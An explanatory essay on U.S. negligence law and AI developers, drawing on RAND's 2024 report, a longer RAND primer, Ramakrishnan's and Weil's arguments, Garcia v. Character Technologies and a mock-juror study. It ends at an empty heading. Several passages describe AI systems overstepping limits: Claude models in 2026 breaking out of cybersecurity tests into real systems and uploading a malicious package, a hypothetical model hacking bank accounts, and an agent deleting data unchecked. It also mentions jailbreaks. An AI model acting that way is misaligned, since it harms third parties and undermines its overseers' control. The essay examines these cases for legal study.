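# How Gregory Smith's 2024 RAND report applies U.S. negligence law to AI developers

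## The report and what a negligence claim requires

*Liability for Harms from AI Systems* (2024) is a short report by Gregory Smith, Karlyn D. Stanley, Krystyna Marcinek, Paul Cormarie and Salil Gunashekar on how U.S. tort law applies to harm from artificial intelligence. Tort law, made mostly by state courts, requires a person who wrongfully harms another to pay for the harm. Its most general branch is negligence, which covers harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Lawsuits over AI are likely to involve negligence. Legal experts interviewed for the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expected civil claims over runaway AI agents to depend on it.

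The RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation in Santa Monica, California, published the report as RR-A3243-4, the fourth in a series of briefing papers on AI governance. insideHPC's *RAND AI Governance Series* (2024), a trade-press notice of the launch that August, says researchers in Europe and the United States wrote the series to show American policymakers what they might learn from the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The same five people wrote this report and the opening paper, *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (2024), which gives an idea of the format: a box of takeaways, a few thousand words of explanation with 47 notes, and some options for the U.S. government.

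According to RAND's *Risk-Based AI Regulation* (2024), these papers came out of a rapid review of recent literature, and their most likely readers are the staff of U.S. legislators. None of the papers attempts a comprehensive analysis or makes definitive recommendations, and a company could not rely on them to predict whether it will lose a particular lawsuit.

Smith is a policy analyst at RAND with a law degree from Columbia, according to his Lawfare author page. His page at the Finnish Institute of International Affairs also lists a research fellowship there and work on crisis simulations about the national security risks of advanced AI. He is the first of the report's five authors, and the negligence analysis is their joint work.

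### The longer primer

RAND published another study of the same law in 2024, and the two are easy to confuse. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (the primer) is 65 pages long and is numbered RR-A3084-1. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, wrote it with Smith and Conor Downey. The primer seems to have come first, since a law blog's post, *AI Liability* (2024), reprinted its key findings on 9 October, and the report's library catalogue record dates from 25 November.

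Smith is the only author the report and the primer share. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey wrote the primer about large-scale harm, for AI developers as well as policymakers. It is longer than the report and has about twelve pages on negligence alone, with separate sections on misuse by third parties, causation, and how juries and settlements work. Later chapters cover products liability, strict liability and public nuisance. The two works overlap heavily in subject, but the report does not necessarily share the primer's conclusions.

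### Where tort law comes from

Judges, not legislatures, developed negligence law case by case, with each decision guiding the next, and they continue to do so. Courts can therefore apply tort law to new technology without a new statute. Congress had enacted no comprehensive law on AI when RAND published the report, so the existing rules applied by default. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan still describes advance regulation of the most capable models as weak, and expects the common law of torts to be the main way of governing them until that changes. State and federal courts have begun to hear the first large batch of tort suits over such models.

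Each state has its own tort law. The American Law Institute, a private association of judges, professors and practising lawyers, condenses the states' decisions into volumes called the Restatements of Torts. Judges often cite them, but a rule in a Restatement binds a state's courts only after those courts adopt it. In October 2024, the Institute's Council approved a project on AI, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, which is to draw its principles from existing tort doctrine. Ramakrishnan is among the people listed on the project.

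The differences between states are a practical problem for AI developers because one model can injure people in all fifty. According to the primer's key findings, complicated choice-of-law rules determine which state's law governs a dispute, and these depend partly on where the harm happened. Lay juries then apply broad phrases such as "reasonable care" to facts no earlier jury has seen. After a large accident, a developer could face many suits at once under different rules, and the combined liability could bankrupt it. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey also point out that the cost and risk of a trial give developers and their insurers a strong reason to settle. If they do, many disputes will end without a ruling, and the law will become clear more slowly than the number of lawsuits would suggest.

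### The five elements

A person who sues for negligence, the plaintiff, has to prove five things: duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and damage. The claim fails if any one of them is not proved. Lawyers count them slightly differently, and *Liability and Risk Management*, a guide from the legal directory Super Lawyers, combines the two kinds of cause, but the content is the same.

An invented case illustrates these requirements. A developer sells a pharmacy chain access to a language model, and the chain, the deployer, builds the model into an app that answers customers' questions about medicines. The app gives one customer a dosage for a heart drug that is ten times too high. The customer takes that dose, spends a week in hospital, and sues the developer.

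The first question is whether the developer had a legal duty to take care towards people like this customer. A judge normally decides this, and the starting point favours the plaintiff because everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property. The primer applies this duty to AI developers too.

Breach means conduct that fell short of reasonable care. A wrong answer from the model does not prove breach, because a careful developer can still release a model that makes mistakes. The customer needs evidence of something the developer should have done differently. Suppose the developer's own tests had shown the model misplacing decimal points in drug doses, and the developer released it anyway without a fix or a warning to the pharmacy. A jury could well call that a breach. Without the test records, the customer would have a much harder time proving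 it, and the developer controls those records until a court orders it to produce them.

To prove factual cause, the customer must meet the "but for" test by showing that the injury probably would not have happened if the developer had taken the missing precaution. If a warning would have led the pharmacy to block questions about doses, the developer's silence was a cause of the overdose. If the pharmacy would have ignored the warning, the silence was not a cause, and a claim based on the missing warning fails however careless the developer was. Factual cause can be hard to prove with language models because the same question can produce a different answer on a second try, and nobody may be able to show that one more round of training would have removed the particular error.

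Proximate cause limits how far down a chain of events responsibility extends. The harm must be of the kind that made the conduct careless. An overdose clearly qualifies if the fault was a known problem with doses. If the customer instead distrusts the app's answer and drives to another pharmacy to check it, and a falling tree hits the car on the way, the app is a factual cause because the customer would not have made the drive without it. But a court would almost certainly treat the accident as too remote. Cases are harder when another person deliberately uses a model to hurt someone, which raises the question of whether the harm was foreseeable.

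The last requirement is damage, which here includes the customer's hospital bill, lost wages and pain. If a pharmacist had spotted the error at the counter, the customer would have no negligence claim, even though the developer's conduct would have been just as careless. Because negligence law compensates only actual injuries, a developer can run a risk for years without owing any damages.

Negligence requires fault, so a developer that took every reasonable precaution is not liable in negligence, even for serious harm. Courts apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, and it holds people liable for harm even if they were careful. Gabriel Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour's dynamite and pet tiger, and argues that frontier AI development belongs in the same class.

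### Who in the supply chain pays

The customer in the example would probably sue the pharmacy chain too. The customer would have to prove the five elements against each defendant separately, and both could be liable, since an injury can have more than one factual cause. The developer will argue that the pharmacy rewrote the model's instructions, switched off a filter, or used a general-purpose product for an untested medical purpose. The pharmacy will answer that it could not guard against a fault the developer had not disclosed. Either account may be true, and the customer would struggle to tell which, having seen only an answer on a phone.

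Real supply chains are often longer than this one. One company trains the model, a second adapts it to a trade, a third puts it into a product and a fourth uses the product on the public. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, on the American Law Institute's project, lists allocating responsibility along this chain among the difficulties peculiar to AI, along with the opacity of the systems and the wide use of open-source code. Open release makes allocating responsibility even harder, because a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download may never learn who deployed it or what they changed.

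State law also differs on how defendants share the damages. In some states a plaintiff can collect the full amount from any one of the defendants at fault, who must then recover the others' shares from them. Elsewhere each defendant pays only its own share, so if the company that built the app has gone bankrupt, the victim bears that part of the loss. States also treat the victim's own carelessness differently. If the customer ignored a correct dose printed on the box, most states would reduce the award, but a few, including Maryland and Virginia, still follow an older rule under which a plaintiff who was at all careless usually recovers nothing.

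Better information would prevent some of these disputes. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to the businesses that build on them, and in the first paper of the series Smith and colleagues list a similar American requirement as an option. That paper is about regulation and does not discuss tort law, but such a rule would affect negligence suits. A pharmacy chain that had the dose tests on file could hardly claim ignorance, and a developer that had provided them could better defend itself against a claim that it gave no warning.

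### The overall finding and the neighbouring questions

*Navigating AI liability*, a staff article published on the New York local news site FingerLakes1.com on 19 November 2024, summarises "a new report" on tort law and AI without giving its title or authors. The date and subject fit Smith and colleagues' report, but the primer covers most of the same topics, so the article suggests what the report concludes but is weak evidence for the details.

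According to that summary, injured people could sue developers or deployers for failing to take reasonable care. Courts could look to industry standards and safety practices to decide whether a defendant had taken reasonable care, but those standards remain underdeveloped for AI. Tort law is flexible enough to cover the new cases, but their outcomes are hard to predict. *Navigating AI liability* also mentions encouraging policymakers and industry leaders to write clearer safety guidelines, and the possibility of replacing the states' separate rules with a uniform federal liability standard.

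Besides negligence and the supply chain, the report lists three open questions. The first is whether an AI system is a "product". If it is, plaintiffs could sue over a defective design, and courts would judge that design by what consumers expect or by weighing its risks against its usefulness. The second is whether the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects a model's output when the output resembles speech, as it would in a defamation case. The third is whether Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online platforms from liability for what other people post, also covers text that a company's own model generates.

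The primer is more definite about developers' legal risk. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey agree that it is substantially uncertain how courts will apply existing doctrine, but they conclude that developers already face considerable liability, especially those that build or release models without rigorous safety procedures. They add that developers can reduce this risk by taking more care. They also warn that if the law stays unclear, some developers may become too cautious while others ignore the risk of liability altogether.

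## Duty of care and foreseeable harm

A plaintiff with a physical injury or damaged property will usually have little trouble showing that the developer owed a duty of care. *Navigating AI liability*, in what appears to be a summary of Smith and colleagues' report, mentions negligence suits against developers, which make sense only if developers can owe such a duty. The key findings of the primer, *AI Liability*, are firmer. They apply the general duty to AI developers by default, even if no legislature or agency ever writes a liability rule for AI, so a developer that wants an exception has to argue for one.

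As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), a company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, not just its customers. A contract can sometimes narrow the duty, so a user who accepts a chatbot's terms of service may give up some claims. If someone else uses the model to write a worm that disables a hospital's computers, the hospital hasn't given up any claims this way because it never accepted the terms.

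### Lost money and emotional distress

Negligence law gives much weaker protection to people who lose money or suffer distress without any physical injury. Judges worry that one careless act can cause such losses to thousands of strangers, leaving no clear limit on liability. In *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods v. Finlandia Center* (2001), New York's highest court rejected a delicatessen's claim for weeks of lost trade after part of an office tower's wall collapsed and the city closed nearby streets. The court held that the tower's owner had no duty to protect the shop from loss of income alone. Courts make exceptions, for instance when a professional adviser gives a client careless advice. For emotional distress, many states require the plaintiff to have been in physical danger or to have seen a close relative hurt.

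These limits matter for language models, which mostly affect people through words. Suppose a company's AI sales agent malfunctions and defrauds a customer, or a carelessly released model talks to a child in a highly sexualised way and causes severe distress. Ramakrishnan argues that under existing doctrine the developer would owe no duty in either case, however negligent it had been. A customer defrauded by a human salesperson could sue that person and usually the employer. But an AI model is not a legal person and cannot commit fraud, so there may be nobody to sue, which Ramakrishnan calls the "remedial black-hole problem".

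The gap may even include an example from *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, in which a user asks a model to make money and the model does so by hacking into bank accounts. Van der Merwe and colleagues think the developer could plausibly be liable. But because the victims lost only money, the developer could argue that it owed them no duty, unless a court treated their bank balances as property or found an exception.

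Ramakrishnan wants judges to widen the duty so that developers must take reasonable care not to release AI agents that do things which would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. Under a second version, borrowed from products liability, the test would be whether the model violated clear safety expectations of consumers or third parties. Ramakrishnan regards the two versions as largely compatible. Either way, the claim would still be for negligence, and a developer that had taken reasonable care would not be liable if its agent committed fraud. Ramakrishnan considers two other solutions and finds both inadequate. Holding developers liable for their models as employers are liable for their staff is conceptually difficult because negligence and intent are hard to define for a model. Products liability would not cover harm from models that a company never sold, such as those it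 uses internally or those that thieves copy from its servers.

The proposal keeps some of the limit that judges want, since it covers only behaviour that closely resembles serious wrongdoing. A chatbot's investment tip that was merely poor would presumably fall outside it. The proposal could be difficult to apply, though, because fraud normally requires a person to know that a statement is false, or not to care whether it is true, and a court would have to find some equivalent for a model. Legislatures can avoid that problem by creating specific claims, as California did in 2025 with Senate Bill 243, which lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots.

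### Foreseeing a kind of harm

Foreseeability can come up several times in one lawsuit. In many states the judge considers it when deciding on duty, by asking whether the defendant's conduct created a foreseeable risk to people like the plaintiff. The jury may consider it again when deciding whether the defendant took adequate precautions and whether the injury was too remote. The test is objective and depends on what a reasonable developer would have anticipated at the time, given the information it had or could have obtained, so a developer can lose even if it never thought about the risk.

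Harm can be foreseeable even if the developer did not foresee the particular output. In the pharmacy example, nobody could have predicted that the app would multiply one customer's dose by ten. But a reasonable developer could easily have predicted that a language model would sometimes get doses wrong, and an overdose is the kind of harm to expect from such errors. Similarly, courts hold a driver who knowingly goes out with faulty brakes liable for a collision, even though the driver did not know which car they would hit.

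A model's unpredictability can help the plaintiff, because if a developer knows that its model behaves erratically, then erratic behaviour is a known risk. In Van der Merwe and colleagues' bank-hacking example, neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted the hacking, but it was at least arguably foreseeable to the developer. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) also warns against trusting developers' predictions of great benefits while accepting their lawyers' argument that harm is impossible to predict. That criticism is fair, but it proves less than a plaintiff needs, since a chief executive's general warning about dangerous AI is poor evidence that the company should have foreseen errors in drug doses.

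California's Assembly Bill 316, enacted in 2025, bars defendants from avoiding civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. They can still offer evidence that the harm was unforeseeable.

Whether the harm was foreseeable will depend largely on how broadly a court describes it. The pharmacy's customer would call it "wrong medical information", while the developer would call it a tenfold error about one heart drug, in an app whose instructions the pharmacy had rewritten. The customer's broader description has an advantage because plaintiffs can increasingly point to widely recognised categories of AI risk, as the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights observes. These categories include bias, misuse, overreliance and hallucination (confident but false output).

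The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks it may be difficult to show that a particular use of a general-purpose model was foreseeable, because such a model has so many possible uses. An American court might accept that argument for an unusual use, but it is weak for common uses, such as asking a chatbot about medicines.

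A developer has a better defence if its model caused harm through an ability that careful testing had not revealed and no researcher had described. Van der Merwe and colleagues say it is unclear how courts will decide which injuries are unforeseeable. Even a good defence of this kind would not last long, because the first incident would put every other developer on notice, as well as the same developer if it kept the model online.

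### Misuse by third parties

Cases of misuse are harder for plaintiffs because another person chose to cause the harm. According to the primer *AI Liability*, most American courts will still hold a defendant liable for negligently enabling someone else's harmful act if that act was reasonably foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a system without carefully testing how people might misuse it and without effective safeguards. Within months, somebody uses it to write a computer worm that causes millions of dollars of property damage. The plaintiffs have a strong case because the attacker could not have made the worm without the system and reasonably effective safeguards would have prevented it.

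Companies already face comparable claims over stolen data. Fathom, an AI governance organisation, notes that victims of data breaches often sue for negligence when a company ignored a known vulnerability or failed to encrypt its files. The claim is based on the company's carelessness, even though a hacker took the data.

Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey note that people openly debate the risks of advanced AI and that several leading developers take significant precautions against them, which tends to show that misuse is foreseeable. A developer that trains its model to refuse requests for malware would struggle to argue that it could not foresee that misuse. The misuse is also foreseeable to a competitor that omits such safeguards, because a reasonable developer would have noticed what the others were doing. Although safeguards can show that a developer foresaw the misuse, they are also evidence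 that it took care.

A defendant can argue that many of these risks were new when the primer appeared and had not yet caused harm, and that a speculative danger is different from an observed one. This argument has become weaker for computer attacks since 2024. Ramakrishnan cites Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A company that later releases a similar model without safeguards will struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen an attack. The argument remains stronger for kinds of misuse that have no precedent.

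Even strong evidence of foreseeability may not be enough to establish liability. Some courts hold a defendant liable only if the misuse was readily or especially foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair, and that some courts have protected manufacturers from liability for plainly foreseeable misuse.

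States can differ sharply on duty of care, as they have in gun cases. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed shooting victims no duty to take reasonable care in marketing and distributing handguns. Two years later, Indiana's supreme court allowed the city of Gary to sue gun makers and dealers for negligence. In 2005, Congress passed a statute that protects the gun industry from most suits over criminal misuse of guns. The statute does not cover AI, so state judges would have to decide whether to give AI developers similar protection.

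They would have less reason to do so for a company that runs its model on its own servers. The company can watch for misuse and cut off a user, whereas a gun maker loses control of a gun after selling it. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download is more like the gun maker, though it could have chosen not to publish.

Developers may also blame users who "jailbreak" a model by getting around its safeguards, often with cleverly worded requests. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* discusses the argument that a jailbreak breaks the chain of causation, but would accept it only for sophisticated attempts. This distinction fits the foreseeability test reasonably well, because a developer should expect people to use a trick circulating on social media, but perhaps not one that took a team of experts months to find.

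### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to apply negligence law to a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The company's app, Character.AI, lets users talk to AI characters. According to the complaint, Setzer became addicted to it and had romantic and sexual conversations with characters based on *Game of Thrones*. The app was rated for ages twelve and over until August 2024. Garcia also alleged that Google, citing its safety and fairness policies, had refused to release an earlier chatbot by the same founders, and that Google employees had worried that users would read too much meaning into a chatbot's words.

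The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, but on 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed the negligence claim to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes Conway's finding that the defendants, by releasing the app to the public, "created a foreseeable risk of harm" that they were in a position to control. Her finding follows Florida's general rule that people owe a duty when their conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk.

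Conway tied the risk to the release of the app rather than to any particular message, which supports the view that a plaintiff need not show that a developer could predict individual outputs. But the complaint repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew about the dangers, so the ruling is less helpful to a plaintiff who can show only that a developer should have known.

The case did not test the limits on liability for emotional harm either, because Garcia was suing over a death. MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reports that Conway dismissed a separate claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, finding that the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment.

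Conway decided only that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty, and the ruling does not bind other courts. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman warned that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope, but said such lawsuits might instead overwhelm the AI industry. Garcia's case did not show which would happen because it never reached a jury. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with four related cases, and no court found that the defendants had breached the alleged duty.

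Ramakrishnan lists further suits against OpenAI but cites only the complaints, which are the plaintiffs' accounts, not rulings on duty. The family of a teenager, Adam Raine, sued in August 2025, and seven more suits followed on 6 November. In three of those seven, the user survived and is suing over psychological harm, so these cases could test the limits on liability for emotional injury, which Garcia's case did not address.

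*First County Bank v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in December 2025 for the estate of a woman killed by her son, alleges that ChatGPT confirmed the son's delusion that his mother was conspiring against him. The general duty can protect someone who never used the product, but the estate would have to show that a killing was a foreseeable result of the chatbot's replies. The gun cases are an imperfect guide because, unlike someone who buys a gun to commit a crime, the son did not turn to the chatbot for a weapon.

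## Judging reasonable care when the technology is unsettled

After showing a duty, a plaintiff must prove breach, usually by naming a precaution that the developer did not take. The jury then decides whether a reasonable developer would have taken it. In the pharmacy example, the customer could argue that the developer should have warned the chain about the misplaced decimal points, or should have blocked questions about doses until it had fixed the problem. The customer needs to win on only one of these arguments and will probably focus on the cheapest precaution, because failing to take it is the hardest to excuse.

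Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that the standard of care is the same for an unpaid hobbyist and a paid expert. Both are expected to know commonly used techniques, but they don't have to adopt research that is not yet well established in practice. That limit probably helps AI developers more than most defendants, since many methods for making models safer are only a year or two old.

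A statute can settle in advance whether conduct was reasonable. If a driver runs a red light and hits someone, the jury does not have to decide whether stopping would have been reasonable. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts often treat the violation of a statute meant to prevent that sort of harm as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Plaintiffs suing AI developers will seldom find a rule as clear as the one against running a red light. Ramakrishnan cites new laws in California and New York that require large developers to write safety protocols against catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But the companies choose many of the precautions themselves.

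In an apparent summary of Smith and colleagues' report, *Navigating AI liability* gives underdeveloped safety standards and the complexity of the technology as reasons why verdicts on AI could be unpredictable. When a car's brakes fail, an engineer can tell the jury how long the part should have lasted and what a better one would have cost. Comparable figures are hard to find for safeguards on a language model. Choi quotes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide in which the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology concedes a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". Experts therefore disagree about both how to measure the risk and how much of it a developer should accept.

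### The Hand formula

Lawyers often express reasonable care through the Hand formula, named after Judge Learned Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the resulting loss (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). Omitting a precaution is negligent if *B* is less than *P* × *L*. On that reasoning, the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

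Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the useful comparison is between the burden of one precaution and the expected harm that it would prevent:

*B* < (*P*₀ − *P*₁) × *L*

Here *P*₀ is the probability of harm without the precaution and *P*₁ is the probability with it.

In an example with invented figures, a developer tests a model's hacking skills, and there is a 2% chance that the model will get out of the test system and do $50 million of harm. Isolating the test system costs $200,000 and cuts the chance to 1.5%, which reduces the expected harm by 0.005 × $50 million, or $250,000. Failing to isolate the system is a breach because isolation costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

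Suppose the developer could also pay staff $400,000 to watch every test, which would cut the chance by another half a percentage point. This step would also prevent $250,000 of expected harm, which is less than it costs, so reasonable care does not require it. The cost of each step should be compared separately with the harm it prevents. Together the two steps cost $600,000 and prevent $500,000 of expected harm, so a developer that presented them to the jury as one package could make skipping both look reasonable.

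In a real case, the experts would probably disagree about how much isolation reduces the risk. The developer's expert might estimate 0.1 percentage points, which would make isolation worth $50,000, while the plaintiff's expert might estimate 1 percentage point, which would make it worth $500,000. The break-even point is 0.4 percentage points, so the verdict could depend on which expert the jurors believe. Both experts could be honest, because it would take thousands of comparable tests under each arrangement to distinguish a 2% risk from a 1.5% risk. If the jurors cannot choose between the experts, the developer should win, because the plaintiff has the burden of proof.

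This disagreement matters less when the possible harm is larger. If an escape could do $500 million of harm, isolation is worth $500,000 even on the lower estimate, and leaving it out is a breach whichever expert the jury believes. The plaintiff would still have to persuade the jury that the harm could be that large, which is also a guess when the accident is unprecedented.

Jurors seldom see the formula. Judges usually tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and jurors may resent a company that put a price on injuries. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages against Ford, partly because of evidence that its managers had weighed the cost of a safer fuel system for the Pinto against deaths and injuries.

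### The 2026 testing incidents

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four real incidents from 2026 that resemble the invented one. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real systems outside the test environment. Their instructions described the tests as simulations, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment.

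Smith and colleagues wrote two years before these incidents, so the following application of negligence law is an illustration, not their view or any court's finding. If the owner of one of the outside systems sued, the obvious precaution to name would be checking, before each test, that the model could not reach the internet. Such a check would take little effort compared with the damage that a capable hacking model could do. It would also satisfy the but-for test, because the model could not have reached the owner's system without a connection.

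Anthropic could reply that it meant to isolate the tests and that somebody made a mistake. This defence is weak if that person was a careless employee, because employers are liable for their staff's carelessness at work. It is stronger if the company had a sensible checking procedure that failed for an unusual reason. A company that ran the next test on the same set-up after learning of a break-in would have little excuse.

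The owner could instead argue that Anthropic should have trained the models to stop when they found signs that a system was real. This claim is much harder to prove, because an expert would have to show what training would have worked and how much it would have reduced the risk.

Even a clear breach might not lead to compensation. Ramakrishnan discusses a model that repeatedly gets into a company's online database without damaging anything, so the company loses only what it spends on investigating and protecting itself. Tort law currently offers no compensation for those expenses.

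### Objections from Choi and Weil

Choi supports negligence claims against AI developers but suspects that "reasonable care" may be the wrong test for them. The test works well when a community broadly agrees on good practice. Software developers never have, despite long-standing attempts to define reasonable software development. They remain sharply divided, and there is little evidence that any one approach is obviously safer. If AI developers are divided in the same way, each side in a lawsuit will find a respectable expert, and jurors will have no good basis for choosing between them.

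Choi acknowledges that AI developers may find it easier to agree because they are relatively few and use broadly similar methods. If they do not agree, Choi suggests applying the standard that courts use for doctors and lawyers, who breach their duty only if they depart from an established custom of their profession. Where there are several schools of thought, following a minority school is enough to meet the standard. Experts would have to testify about what AI developers actually do, and a developer could still lose a case over an obviously unacceptable practice.

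If this rule applied to AI developers, a handful of competing companies could set a low standard and then rely on it. Licensing bodies guard against that in medicine and law, but AI developers have none. Choi's objection also applies to some precautions much more than others. Engineers who disagree about how to train a safe model can still agree that nobody should start a hacking test without checking the network connection.

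Weil doubts that plaintiffs will always be able to name a precaution. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) points out that a plaintiff must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that not building the system does not count. In Noema, Weil adds that courts are unlikely to consider whether it is reasonable to train and deploy advanced systems with poorly understood capabilities and goals. Similarly, courts consider whether a driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth making.

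In the invented example, a 1.5% chance of $50 million of harm remains after the developer isolates its test system, which is an expected loss of $750,000. If no further precaution is worth its cost, the victims bear all of that loss under negligence law. Under strict liability, which Weil favours, the developer would have to pay for it and might decide the test was not worth running.

Recent plaintiffs have named precautions, though. According to Ramakrishnan, the Raine family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before Google's Gemini. Several other suits make similar allegations. Finishing the tests is a precaution short of abandoning the model, but the families would still have to prove that the missing tests would have revealed the danger and that OpenAI would have acted on the results. Weil's objection is most persuasive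 for behaviour that no known test would have caught.

### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability largely because negligence can account for a model's benefits to people other than its developer. For example, a developer might have to decide how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever somebody used an answer for self-harm, it might make the model refuse far more often than desirable. Under negligence law, it would have to pay only if giving the information was unjustified.

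According to Ramakrishnan, Weil answers that governments can reward the benefits of AI separately, with grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the developer's reasons for refusing to answer a particular question. A subsidy for particular capabilities might, but it would take great expertise to run, and legislatures are unlikely to create one.

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence law gives developers better incentives than strict liability to prevent disasters large enough to bankrupt them. A company with $5 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so under strict liability it gains nothing by making a $200 billion disaster less severe if the smaller disaster would still bankrupt it. Negligence law gives it a further reason to be careful, because it owes nothing if it took reasonable care.

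Ramakrishnan's invented figures only partly support this. The $5 billion company faces a 2% risk of a $200 billion disaster. It can cut the risk to 1% for $10 million, to 0.5% for $50 million or to 0.1% for $200 million. Under the Hand formula it should choose the $200 million option, because the last $150 million of spending prevents $800 million of expected harm. But a company that considered only its own expected costs would choose the $10 million option and accept a 1% chance of losing $5 billion, for a total expected cost of $60 million. It would make the same choice under strict liability. Negligence law changes the outcome only if courts accept the $50 million option as reasonable care, since $50 million with no liability is cheaper than $60 million.

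### The malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan accepts that proving breach can be an unfair burden. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to commit suicide, the family can probably find evidence of carelessness eventually, but the cost and uncertainty of the search reduce the settlement they can expect. Expert witnesses may be especially hard to find, because many qualified people used to work for the leading AI companies and may still own shares in them, or need the companies' cooperation to study their models.

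Ramakrishnan would therefore add a malfunction doctrine to negligence law. A plaintiff who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could go to the jury, which could find breach without further evidence. The idea comes from products liability and from *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets jurors infer negligence from the accident itself. In the classic English case, *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by, who did not have to explain how it had come loose. Under a stronger version of the proposal, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

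Courts would have to decide what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan would reuse the two tests from the proposed wider duty of care. An AI system would malfunction if it did something that would be serious wrongdoing by human standards, or if it violated a clear safety expectation. The Claude break-ins might meet either test, but Anthropic could argue that they fail the first because a person who believed the targets were simulated would have lacked criminal intent.

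Everyday errors would be harder to classify. Customers expect a pharmacy's app to give correct doses, but even a careful developer may release a model that occasionally gets one wrong. A single overdose is therefore weaker evidence of carelessness than a falling barrel.

The doctrine could also leave the public knowing less about how AI companies work, since plaintiffs would have less need to investigate. Ramakrishnan expects them to investigate anyway, because evidence of serious wrongdoing can bring punitive damages. Plaintiffs would also still have to prove causation, which the doctrine does not cover.

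### An experiment with mock jurors

If judges sent more cases to juries in this way, outcomes would depend more on how jurors assign fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in an online experiment with 199 participants in the United States. They first taught participants simple tests for lack of care, factual cause and foreseeability. Each participant then judged two of four invented cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data, and divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person who used it and the AI system itself. Participants repeated the task after learning that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault.

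In the first round, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. One participant gave it 65% of the fault for deleting important data without checking with anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company that had deployed it. A real juror who reasoned this way would be judging the wrong party, because breach depends on whether the people and companies behind the system took reasonable care.

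When participants could no longer assign fault to the AI system, its share often went to someone other than the deployer. The victim, the user or both received a larger share in 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI system (73%). This figure may overstate the shift, because everyone's share tends to rise when one party is removed. For example, three participants first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. Scaling up the first three shares in proportion gives about 12%, 47% and 41%, the exact numbers one participant chose. Another chose 25%, 30% and 45%, which reduced the deployer's share and more than doubled the victim's. Compared with proportional scaling, fault shifted to the victim or user in 26 of 95 responses (27%).

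In a third round, Nguyen and colleagues taught some participants about state rules under which a small change in a party's share of fault can bar the victim from recovering any damages or make one defendant liable for all of them. A live calculator displayed the resulting payments. The participants rarely moved a share across a legal threshold, and those who did gave other reasons.

The participants decided from short written descriptions, without hearing lawyers or discussing the case with other jurors. They also had no separate developer to blame, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about claims against the company that built the model.

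Nguyen and colleagues suggest that anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care should be liable for the full damages, even if others were also at fault. This would help a victim when the user has no money, but the victim would still recover less when jurors shift fault to the victim.

### The American Law Institute's project

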